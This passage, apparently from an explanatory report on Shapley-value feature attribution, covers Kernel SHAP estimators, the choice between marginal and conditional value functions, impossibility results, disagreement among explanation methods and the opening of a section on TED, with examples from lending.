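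v_odd(S) = (v(S) − v(Sᶜ)) / 2 and v_even(S) = (v(S) + v(Sᶜ)) / 2.

The even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement, and it contributes nothing to any Shapley value. If the order in which features join is reversed, each feature subtracts from the even part whatever it added in the original order, so its average contribution is zero. Paired sampling splits the regression into separate problems for the even and odd parts, which keeps the even part from affecting the attributions. It isn't guaranteed to do better than independent sampling, because m/2 pairs cover the coalitions less well than m independent draws, but it did better on every dataset in their comparison.

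### Newer estimators

Musco and Witter change which coalitions the algorithm draws. A leverage score measures how much one row of data matters to a regression's solution, and they show that in this regression the score depends only on the coalition's size. Their method, Leverage SHAP, picks a size uniformly at random and then a random coalition of that size. With 20 features, each size has a 5.3% chance, whereas the basic Kernel SHAP rule gives size 1 a 14.8% chance and size 10 only 2.8%. The regression then reweights the coalitions to compensate for this sampling.

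Leverage SHAP provably gets close to the best possible additive fit, with high probability, using a number of model evaluations roughly proportional to M log M, where M is the number of features. The allowed gap grows with that fit's own error, so the guarantee is weak for models with strong interactions. In experiments on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's version of Kernel SHAP, and its advantage was especially large with few samples per feature.

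Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, replace the additive fit with a more flexible one. They train an ensemble of decision trees, f, to imitate the value function, and use the identity

φ(v) = φ(f) + φ(v − f).

Fast algorithms compute the first term exactly for trees. The method estimates the second term from samples, which leaves little to estimate if f approximates v well. To avoid bias, it tests each f only on coalitions outside its training data.

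With 40 coalitions per feature, the tree version's average error was 11 times lower than Permutation SHAP's, which samples orders of the features, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. These ratios compare averages over eight datasets, and Leverage SHAP was better on one of them. For datasets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was itself a random forest, which should be easy to approximate with trees. With few model calls, the tree version did worse than Kernel SHAP.

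PolySHAP can also include terms above second order, and it must do so to improve on paired sampling. In tests on 15 prediction tasks, third-order terms produced clear gains on several datasets with few features. But the number of possible triples grows from 1,140 with 20 features to 166,650 with 101, so the method can include only a small fraction of them when there are many features. With 60 or more features, the improvements were modest.

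The odd estimator, OddSHAP, assumes that only a few of these interactions matter. It uses a different set of terms, in which interactions among an odd number of features belong entirely to the odd part, and ignores the rest. A tree ensemble first identifies the most promising interactions, and a regression then fits them along with the single features, using about one term for every ten samples. With the SHAP library's default number of samples for 20 features, the regression can include 189 interactions.

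Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP on eight tasks with about 100 samples per feature. It had the best average rank, although the regression-adjusted method was slightly more accurate on the language and image models. With 10,000 samples, OddSHAP's error was 6 to 62 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on all but one dataset, where the gain was even larger. With fewer than ten samples per feature, OddSHAP uses only the tree ensemble. Its own computing time grows with the cube of the sample size.

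All of these methods fix how coalitions are sampled before any results come in. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026) instead chooses each new pair of coalitions based on what remains uncertain after the earlier ones. Its statistical model assumes that coalitions with similar members have similar values. Averaged over 14 tasks, the method had the lowest error at every budget and needed up to about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy.

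Choosing coalitions this way takes time, so OddSHAP is still faster when one evaluation takes 0.01 seconds. The adaptive method is faster once an evaluation takes about 0.1 seconds. A model that takes a millisecond per row needs that long with 100 background rows, if the calls run one after another. Witter is an author of all five papers on these newer estimators, and the papers' test sets overlap, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

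### A precise estimate can still miss the question

These estimators all take the value function as given, and Mayer and Wüthrich explicitly leave its choice to other work. A narrow confidence interval around the attribution for debt therefore means only that another draw of coalitions, with the same value function, would give nearly the same attribution.

Even a perfect estimate for a fixed value function may not help. The exact attributions for the sickness score were +1 for each symptom. Fever alone and cough alone are complements, and both score 5. Their odd part is therefore zero, and the 5 belongs entirely to the even part, which Shapley values ignore. If both of these scores were 0, or both were 500, each attribution would still be 1. A patient with both symptoms therefore can't learn from the attributions what her score would be without the fever.

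## Attributions when input features are correlated

When features are correlated, there are several reasonable ways to define the value function v(S), and they can lead to very different attributions.

Features in loan applications are usually correlated. For example, people with large debts tend to have large monthly repayments. If a program treats an applicant's repayments as known and her debt as missing, it could fill in debt figures from all applicants or only from those with similar repayments.

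### Three value functions

Let x be the applicant's feature values and X those of a randomly drawn applicant. The subscript S marks the features in the coalition, and S̄ marks the missing ones.

The baseline value function takes every missing value from a single reference row b:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_S̄).

The marginal value function averages the output over the values that the missing features take in the whole population:

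v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)].

The conditional value function averages only over people who share the applicant's known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

A program estimates the marginal function from background rows. Each row supplies all the missing values together, which preserves correlations among the missing features and removes only those between missing and known features. The marginal function is therefore the average of many baseline functions, one per background row. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that marginal attributions are also averages of baseline attributions.

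If the features are independent, the known values give no information about the missing ones, so the marginal and conditional functions are equal. Many papers call the marginal function "interventional" and the conditional function "observational".

### What Kernel SHAP computes

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional value function. Computing it requires the distribution of the missing features given the known ones for every coalition, which is rarely known. Kernel SHAP therefore assumes that the missing features are independent of the known ones and draws their values from the background data. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, point out that the method uses this assumption only in this step, so the regression works with any value function.

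Kernel SHAP is defined using conditional expectations but usually computes marginal ones. One can regard its output as a rough estimate of the conditional attributions or as a proper estimate of the marginal attributions. Researchers disagree about which a user should want.

### A model that uses only one of two features

A hypothetical model has two features, debt (x₁) and monthly repayments (x₂). Both follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. The model outputs x₁ and does not use x₂, so its average output is 0. For an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 1.

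| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| debt | 1 | 1 |
| repayments | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The functions differ only when repayments alone are known. The marginal function fills in debt from the whole population, whose mean debt is 0. The conditional function fills in debt from people whose repayments are 1, and their expected debt is 0.9.

With the marginal function, debt contributes 1 whether it is added first or second, and repayments contribute nothing, so debt gets 1 and repayments get 0. With the conditional function, debt contributes 1 if it is added first but only 0.1 if repayments are already known, so it gets (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. Repayments get (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45.

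The marginal attributions correctly show that changing the repayments figure would not change the output. The conditional attribution for repayments is 0.45 because anyone who knew only the applicant's repayments could predict a high output, not because the model uses repayments.

The difference is clearest when the features are always equal. A second model that outputs x₂ would then agree with the first on every real applicant. Both models would get conditional attributions of (0.5, 0.5), but the marginal attributions would be (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. Marginal attributions depend on the model's formula even when the choice of formula doesn't change the output for any real applicant.

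### The case for changing inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal function is the right one. They distinguish an applicant's actual debt from the number entered into the computer. Actual debt and repayments may influence each other or share a common cause, but the causal structure inside the computer is simple because the entered numbers are the only causes of the output.

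An attribution should therefore describe what happens when someone sets some of those numbers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(X_S = x_S). Setting X_S leaves the other features with their usual joint distribution, so the expected output is exactly the marginal v(S), whereas observing that X_S equals x_S would also change what one expects of the other features. Computing v(S) doesn't require knowing how debt and repayments affect each other in real life.

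On this view, Kernel SHAP computes the right quantity, and the only mistake was to call it an approximation. Janzing and colleagues say they want to stop others from "improving" the method by estimating the conditional function more accurately, citing the work of Aas and colleagues as an example.

They also explain why repayments can get 0.45 in the example without breaking the rule that a feature that contributes nothing gets a Shapley value of zero. The rule concerns contributions to the value function, not the model's formula. Repayments raise the conditional v from 0 to 0.9 when they join the empty coalition, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

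### The case for conditioning

Aas and colleagues treat the conditional definition as correct, so for them the independence assumption is a source of error. They say Kernel SHAP may give "a completely wrong answer" when features are highly dependent, even for a linear model.

Their alternative keeps the regression and changes how the program fills in missing values. One version assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, for which the conditional distributions have exact formulas. Another makes no such assumption and gives each training row a weight of

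exp(−D² / 2σ²),

where D measures how far the row is from the applicant on the known features. Rows that resemble her count for more. If σ is extremely large, all rows count equally and the result is ordinary Kernel SHAP. The weighting works best when few features are known, since close matches become rare as their number grows. The authors therefore also combine the methods, using weights for coalitions of up to three features and the normal distribution for larger ones.

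In simulations with three normally distributed features and a linear model, every version beat ordinary Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed features, the best combination reduced the average error from 1.182 to 0.199. In *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021) later reported even more accurate estimates from a method that models the dependence more flexibly.

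Janzing and colleagues ran experiments that favored the marginal function. They used linear models and took the correct attribution of a feature to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. Aas and colleagues measured error against the conditional Shapley values. Both groups assumed an answer to the question in dispute, so their experiments can't settle it. The simulations by Aas and colleagues do show that their methods estimate the conditional attributions much better than Kernel SHAP does.

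Their example with real data shows most clearly how much this matters in lending. It uses a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' account histories. The two approaches gave similar attributions for features that were almost independent of the rest, but widely different ones for strongly dependent features. The researchers then sorted the features into twelve groups of correlated features and added up the attributions within each group. Grouping makes an explanation easier to read, but it evidently doesn't remove the disagreement. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most according to the conditional method lowered it most according to Kernel SHAP.

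### Inputs that no applicant could have

Another objection to the marginal function is that it evaluates the model on combinations of values that rarely or never occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a model whose features are age and possession of a driver's licence. Filling in missing values independently can produce a licensed driver below the minimum age. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which a third feature is the product of the first two. If the program fixes the first two and draws the third from other rows, the third will almost never equal their product.

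Such cases are common even in the simple debt example. Among people whose repayments are 1, about 95% have debts between 0.03 and 1.77. When the program draws debts from the whole population, more than half fall outside that range.

Averaging over artificial inputs does no harm when the model outputs x₁ everywhere. But training does little to constrain a neural network or random forest in regions without data, so its output there may be close to arbitrary, and the marginal function averages that output into the explanation. Kumar and colleagues add that a dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against artificial ones.

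### Mortality, lending and leukaemia

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argue that neither function is better in general.

The researchers first demonstrated the difference on US health survey data from 25,535 people. They used a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). BMI's marginal attribution was zero, as expected. When they included BMI among the features to explain, its conditional attribution was substantial because BMI correlates with the features the model uses, and the conditional attributions of those features fell.

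This could help an auditor who worries that a model relies on a protected characteristic through features correlated with it. Chen and colleagues concede that other tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find such features. Like the credit for BMI, the 0.45 for repayments in the earlier example reveals an association but does not show that the model uses the feature.

For their lending case, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time and in that order. If the ranking is good, the predicted risk should fall quickly. It fell far more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, which sometimes put features with little direct effect on the output near the top.

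The result follows almost directly from the design. In a logistic regression, if the attributions explain the log odds, setting a feature to its mean changes the log odds of default by exactly that feature's marginal attribution. The test still fairly illustrates what marginal attributions are good for, which is predicting how the model's output changes when someone edits one number in the file. But a real applicant who pays off a debt will usually change her repayments as well, and she can't change some features, such as her age.

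In their other use case, from biology, the researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal ones. A biologist looking for candidate genes would therefore want conditional attributions, since the lasso may have dropped a gene that affects the drug response.

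However, switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, brought a similar improvement with marginal attributions. The elastic net trained in seconds, whereas estimating the conditional attributions had taken six hours. Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal function for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model. They see a use for the conditional function when the aim is to learn about the world, though judging by their experiment, choosing a different model may be easier.

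### Duplicate features and imaginary causes

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional functions a catch-22. They object to the marginal function because it evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs, and to the conditional function mainly because its attributions depend on which features someone decides to include.

The debt example shows how. Suppose the bank's data contain a second column that duplicates the repayments. The model uses neither column. With three features, debt joins before both copies in a third of the orders and contributes 1. In the other orders at least one copy is already known, and debt contributes only 0.1. Its attribution drops from 0.55 to

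(1/3) · 1 + (2/3) · 0.1 = 0.40,

and each copy of the repayments gets 0.30. With nine copies, debt would get 0.19. The model and the applicant are the same throughout, and the extra columns contain no new information. The marginal attribution for debt stays at 1. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different numbers for a sensitive feature, depending on whether the auditors included its stand-ins.

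Rozenfeld argues against conditioning on causal grounds. If debt determined repayments, it would be natural to let debt join first, which gives attributions of (1, 0). If repayments determined debt, they would join first, and the attributions would be (0.1, 0.9). The conditional attributions of (0.55, 0.45) are the average of these two. Rozenfeld concludes that conditioning treats correlation as causation in both directions at once, and calls the approach "fundamentally flawed". Rozenfeld considers the marginal function's trouble with unrealistic inputs a practical problem that better data or better extrapolation could at least partly fix.

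The averaging itself proves little, because every Shapley value for two features is an average over two orders. The argument depends on reading the conditional function as a claim about causes. The 0.45 is fine for someone who only wants to know how much can be learned about the output from the repayments, since that involves no causal claim. But the argument seems right against people who present conditional attributions as the reasons for a decision.

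### Keeping interventions realistic

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), two of whom had defended the marginal function with Janzing, propose a compromise in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. Their method, ManifoldShap, sets inputs as an intervention does but discards the combinations that fall outside a region Z of realistic data:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

A program can estimate this by filling in missing values from the background data as usual, using a classifier to identify the resulting rows that look realistic, and averaging the model's output over those rows.

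To apply the formula to the debt example, let Z be the region of highest density that contains 95% of applicants. When only repayments are known, the debts remaining in Z average about 0.66 instead of 0, so the attributions are (0.67, 0.33). If Z contains 99.9% of applicants, they are (0.80, 0.20). As Z grows to include everything, they approach the marginal attributions (1, 0). Unless Z includes everything, repayments get some credit although the model does not use them. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between describing the model's causal structure and excluding its behavior on unrealistic inputs.

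ManifoldShap is more robust than interventional attributions to changes in the model's behavior away from the data. In one experiment, a model again output the first of two features, this time with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers then made the model depend on the second feature, but only outside a region meant to contain 99.9% of the data. Its measured test error stayed at zero. Interventional attributions ranked the first feature higher at all 500 test points before the change, but ranked the second higher at more than half of them afterwards. ManifoldShap ranked the second feature higher at 4% of the points before the change and about 10% after it. Conditional attributions ranked the second feature higher at over 30% of the points even before the change.

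The researchers also tested a deliberately biased classifier on records of 6,172 criminal defendants. The classifier used only race on realistic inputs and switched to two irrelevant columns on unrealistic ones. Marginal attributions ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. Conditional attributions did too, because the researchers had made those columns correlate with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. The method still requires someone to decide what counts as realistic, and a poor classifier for Z would presumably bring back the old problem.

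### Choosing the background data

Even with the marginal function fixed, the choice of background rows can change which feature gets the largest attribution. In the three-feature credit model, changing the baseline from someone with no risk factors to someone with only high debt changed the attributions for the applicant with all three risk factors.

Suppose the background contains both kinds of people. Since marginal attributions are averages over the rows, they depend on the mix:

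| Background rows with high debt | Debt | Inquiry | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Debt ranks first when fewer than a third of the background rows have high debt, and last when more than a third do. The average output is the same either way, because every background row scores 0. A bank that drew its background rows from struggling borrowers would tell this applicant that her debt mattered least.

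A single baseline row can be even more arbitrary. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues describes a linear model with height, weight and gender as features and a baseline of all zeros. A man's attribution for gender is 0 under one coding of gender and −10 under the reverse coding, even when the model is adjusted so that its predictions stay the same. Using the average of each feature as the baseline avoids this, but the baseline is then a person who is partly male and partly female, which may never occur in the data.

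There is no neutral background, so an explanation should name the group it uses for comparison.

### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey argue that a Shapley value is underdetermined unless its value function is stated. In July 2026 they proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Most of the items apply to any method, but these six matter especially for Kernel SHAP. The entries on the right are examples of what a bank might write.

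| Checklist item | Possible entry for a loan decision |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Neural network; log odds of default, not the probability |
| Definition of features | 20 columns; debt and repayments listed separately |
| Reference data | 100 approved customers, drawn at random |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Coalition sampling | 2,088 coalitions, paired with their complements |
| Approximation and uncertainty | Random seed, and a standard deviation for each attribution |

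The remaining checklist items cover the mathematical properties the method satisfies, a check that randomizing the model or its training data changes the attributions, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known failure modes that apply. For Kernel SHAP, the failure modes should include correlated features. The checklist's example report on a credit model, which uses a version of SHAP for decision trees, discloses a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. The randomization check may take more work, since Sarpong and Commey's table of published results has no entry for Kernel SHAP.

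The checklist is a proposal that no standards body has adopted. It also leaves the choice of value function to the researcher, so a bank could complete every line and still give the applicant conditional attributions when she wanted to know what the model would do if her debt figure changed.

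## Using attributions to predict a model's behaviour

Even with the marginal value function, an applicant can't tell from her attributions what would happen if one of her figures changed. The sickness score already showed this for an odd model, and *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that we can't count on realistic models to behave better. If the model may be as flexible as a neural network, SHAP attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how it behaves. This applies both to finding which changes would reverse a decision (called recourse) and to checking whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore.

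### One feature, four models

Suppose a credit model predicts the probability of default from debt alone. An applicant owes $30,000, and the background data consist of two people who owe $10,000 and $50,000. Because debt is the only feature, its attribution is the whole difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction for those two people. The table gives four possible models, each linear between the listed points.

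| Model | $10,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 | Attribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 20% | +30 |
| B | 20% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% | +30 |
| C | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% | +30 |
| D | 80% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | −30 |

If the applicant pays off $5,000, her predicted risk falls by 10 points under model A, rises by 10 under model B and stays the same under model C. All three give debt an attribution of +30 points. Model D predicts the same risk as A for any debt between $25,000 and $35,000, but its attribution is −30. The attribution depends on the predictions at $10,000, $30,000 and $50,000, which don't determine the predicted risk just below $30,000.

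### What the theorem says

Bilodeau and colleagues prove their result for all attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the local accuracy property from the hand-worked examples, which means that the attributions add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output over the background. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of models equal the same weighted sum of the attributions for each model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

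Suppose a loan officer uses any rule, possibly a random one, to decide from the attribution alone whether a $5,000 repayment would lower the risk. Models A and B have the same attribution, so the rule gives the answer "yes" with the same probability q for both. Since the repayment lowers the risk under A but not under B, the rule is right about A with probability q and right about B with probability 1 − q.

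The theorem states this in terms of sensitivity, the chance of answering "yes" when that is correct, and specificity, the corresponding chance for "no". If we take the worst case of each over all possible models, the two add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

The argument also applies to models with many features. If a model adds up 20 one-feature functions, each feature's SHAP attribution is its function's output for the applicant minus that function's average over the background data. We can then change the shape of every function near the applicant, as in models A to C, without changing any attribution.

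This requires a class of models rich enough to contain such alternatives, and background data that include people outside the neighborhood in question. Linear models are not rich enough, because debt's attribution in a linear model is its coefficient times the gap between her debt and the average. Anyone who knows the gap can recover the coefficient, unless the gap is zero.

A bank could also require that predicted risk never fall as debt rises. This would rule out all four models in the table. The constraint alone would settle the direction of the effect, but not its size. Two such models could both predict 0% at $10,000, 50% at $30,000 and 60% at $50,000, which gives an attribution of +20 points, while one is flat around $30,000 and the other is steep.

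The theorem concerns what a user can infer from an attribution method's result. SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, so Sarpong and Commey are not quite right to summarize the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing outputs to groups of features instead. It plays down the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, arguing that nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly nonlinear model. But models A and B each consist of only three straight segments, and many people do read a positive attribution for debt as a reason to pay some of it off.

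A better objection is that the theorem describes the worst case and doesn't show how often real models resemble it. Still, Bilodeau and colleagues point out that researchers have already seen many cases in which explanation methods failed in practice. They conclude that once the user's question is precise, evaluating the model many times can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods.

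### Asking the model directly

They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. To find out whether paying off $5,000 would lower the applicant's risk, the bank can change her debt to $25,000 and run the model once more.

Answering questions about a range of changes takes more calls to the model, though Kernel SHAP also needs many. Random queries can also miss rare behavior. If the model does something strange in 1% of the region of interest, 300 random queries have about a 5% chance of missing it.

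Deciding which question to ask is often the harder part. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) list several things people may mean when they call a feature irrelevant. The model's formula may not depend on it anywhere, or may not depend on it near one particular input. The feature may be statistically unrelated to the outcome, or may add no information about it beyond what the other features provide. Removing the feature may leave the best achievable accuracy unchanged, or changing it in the real world may have no effect on the outcome.

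These can differ, as in model C, where debt is irrelevant near the applicant but clearly relevant elsewhere. Raskutti and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't substitute one method for another, or benchmark them against each other, unless the methods target the same meaning. They also point out that a perfectly stable result can still be an answer to the wrong question.

A well-posed question from the applicant might be "Would the bank approve me if I owed $25,000 and my monthly repayments fell accordingly?" The bank then has to work out the new repayments and change both the debt and the repayments. It also has to check the final decision, since a drop of 10 points in predicted risk may not be enough for approval.

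### An irrelevant feature with the largest attribution

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a related criticism using yes-or-no classifiers small enough to check completely. They look for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee a decision whatever the values of the other features. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and otherwise irrelevant. Keeping or changing the decision never requires an irrelevant feature.

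One of their classifiers has four features and outputs 1 if the fourth is 1 and exactly one of the first three is 0. Suppose a bank uses it to send an application to manual review if the applicant is a new customer and exactly one of three required documents is missing. One new customer has supplied all three documents, so the output is 0 and her application is not reviewed. The three documents together guarantee this output, and no smaller set of features does. The documents are therefore relevant, and her customer status is irrelevant.

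The value function here averages the output over every combination of values for the missing features, with all combinations equally likely. The features are therefore independent, so the marginal and conditional value functions are the same.

| Documents known to be present | v, status unknown | v, status known | Contribution of status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 6/16 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 8/16 | 4/16 |
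| 2 | 4/16 | 8/16 | 4/16 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first entry is 3/16 because three of the eight document combinations lack exactly one document, and half of all applicants are new. In a random order, customer status is equally likely to be added after zero, one, two or three documents, so its attribution is the average of the last column, 11/64, or about 0.17. The attributions must add up to 0 − 3/16, which leaves about −0.12 for each document.

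So the one irrelevant feature has the largest attribution. The output would still be 0 if she were an existing customer, even though the positive sign suggests that being new pushed her towards a review.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such classifiers exist for every number of features from four up. In *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), they report results for all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in more than 55% of these functions, but it ranks first in only 1.9%. Most of the functions are nothing like a trained credit model, so we can't infer much from the percentages about how often banks would encounter the problem.

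An example in the same article shows the connection with models A to D. A decision tree predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. It predicts one for every honors student, whatever their background or subject. Among other students, it predicts four for arts students from non-urban households, seven for arts students from urban households, and none for the rest.

For an honors student who studies science and comes from an urban household, honors status alone guarantees the tree's prediction, but honors status gets an attribution of exactly 0. Her subject gets −0.5 and her household +0.08. If we change the predictions for arts students without honors from four and seven to two and three, the tree treats honors students the same way as before, but the attribution for her honors status rises to 0.28 and becomes the largest.

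### Replies and repairs

One could reply that Shapley values and relevance measure different things, so a mismatch between them doesn't refute either. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives this some support by citing a result that each term in a Shapley value measures how far a feature suffices for the output relative to one particular subset of the other features. A Shapley value therefore averages these measurements over many subsets, most of which leave much of the applicant's file unknown.

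The 0.17 does reflect a real effect. If one of the applicant's documents went missing, she would go to manual review only because she is new.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply, arguing mainly that advocates of Shapley explanations had promised more. An early and influential paper said that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero, and readers naturally take "the prediction" to mean the one being explained. The reply seems right about the mathematics, but it doesn't help an applicant who has been told that her customer status mattered most.

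Huang and Marques-Silva later blamed the value function rather than Shapley values themselves. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) proposes a value function that is 1 if the known features guarantee the same decision and 0 otherwise. For the review classifier, v is then 1 only when all three documents are known, so each document gets 1/3 and customer status gets 0. In general, a feature's new attribution is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. For a regression model, the user sets a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same.

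The repair has drawbacks. Computing the new attributions is NP-hard even for some circuit-based classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values have fast exact algorithms. A coalition also gets a value of zero if even one combination of the other features, however unrealistic, would break the guarantee. And because the new attributions are never negative, the applicant can't tell from them whether a feature counted for or against her.

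Létoffé and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation and runs on the existing SHAP software. In this version, v is the probability that the decision stays the same. They tried it on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. The ordinary software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of those inputs, and the modified version did so for none.

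But those trees had more than two possible outputs. For the review classifier, the probability that the output stays at 0 is 1 minus the old value function, so the version that needs less computation reverses the sign of every attribution and still ranks customer status first. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no classifiers can still cause problems. *The Explanation Game* (2025) builds on the stricter version.

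### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists, and 84% said they ran into conflicting explanations in their everyday work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the study compared six attribution methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

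That study is several years old, but the problem persists. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. Their rank correlation (Kendall's tau) on those eight was 0.43, so they ordered 20 of the 28 possible pairs the same way. With so few features, chance could produce that much agreement. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh for SHAP.

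*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies one method, SHAP, to different types of models that make the same predictions, and finds that their attributions can still differ. This isn't necessarily an error, since the models may reach those predictions in different ways. In the credit-risk study, by contrast, mostly the same features mattered in each of the ensemble's models.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some of this is unavoidable when features are nearly interchangeable, as debt and monthly repayments were in the earlier example. Training can produce one model that relies on debt and another, equally accurate, that relies on repayments. A faithful ranking must put debt first for one model and repayments first for the other, so retraining can change the ranking. The only way to keep it both faithful and stable is to leave the two features unranked. The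 core proof is four lines long and has been checked with the proof assistant Lean.

*XALIGN* (2026) recommends agreement between methods as a practical indicator that an explanation is robust. It compares Kernel SHAP, LIME and TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees) on German credit data, and finds that all three show similar patterns for the loan's duration, its amount and the status of the applicant's checking account.

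Agreement between methods makes it less likely that a pattern is an artifact of one method's sampling or settings, but it is poor evidence about the effect of changing a feature. Every complete method gives debt +30 points under models A, B and C, because completeness determines the attribution when there is only one feature. The applicant therefore can't use the methods' agreement to decide whether to pay off any debt.

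### Attributions as leads to test

If a model's output never depends on a feature, the feature's exact marginal attribution is zero for every applicant. A marginal attribution that is clearly different from zero, after allowing for sampling error, therefore shows that the model uses the feature somewhere. A nonzero conditional attribution does not show this, since monthly repayments received 0.45 in a model that ignored them. A model can also use a feature whose marginal attribution is zero, as in the honors student example.

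Attributions are useful for deciding which features to test. Suppose the code of the bank branch that handled the application has a large attribution for many applicants. The bank then knows that its model uses the branch code. It can alter the code in a sample of files and count how many decisions change, and retrain the model without the code to see whether accuracy falls.

Attributions can reveal data errors in a similar way. If somebody entered 999 for "years in present job" when the figure was unknown, those applicants may have extreme attributions for that feature. An analyst could find them quickly by sorting applicants by attribution, then confirm the error on the original forms. A simple check for impossible values would find this error too, so attributions are more useful for finding wrong values that look plausible on their own.

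*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses attributions to monitor deployed models. A lender may wait years to learn who defaults, so it can't yet measure the accuracy of its recent predictions, but it can compare this month's attributions with those from the training period. A sudden shift in the attributions for debt might mean that a data supplier has changed its definitions, or that different kinds of people are applying. The lender still has to find out which, and whether the predictions have become worse.

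*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly treats explanations in general as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. An auditor should be especially careful with attributions that reveal nothing suspicious, because developers can build models whose attributions hide a feature the model uses. An auditor who suspects that a model uses an applicant's sex can test this directly by changing that entry, along with any others that stand in for it, and checking whether the decision changes.

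## TED on tic-tac-toe, loan and staff-retention data

Kernel SHAP produces attributions that the reader must turn into a reason, while Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED) starts from reasons that people supply. In TED's main tests, however, rules generated the reasons because hardly any datasets included human explanations.

### Merging the decision and the reason

Suppose a bank has five past applications, each with features X, a decision Y and an explanation label E.

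| Salary | Debt | Years in job | Decision Y | Explanation E | Merged class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | $20,000 | 8 | approve | high salary | approve, high salary |
| $45,000 | $1,000 | 4 | approve | almost no debt | approve, almost no debt |
| $65,000 | $60,000 | 6 | deny | too much existing debt | deny, too much existing debt |
| $24,000 | $9,000 | 5 | deny | insufficient salary | deny, insufficient salary |
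| $58,000 | $12,000 | 0.5 | deny | insufficient job stability | deny, insufficient job stability |

The version of TED that Hind and colleagues tested numbers every distinct reason, merges each decision and its reason into a single class, and trains an ordinary classification algorithm on these classes. For a new applicant, the trained model predicts one of the merged classes, and the program splits it back into a decision and a reason.

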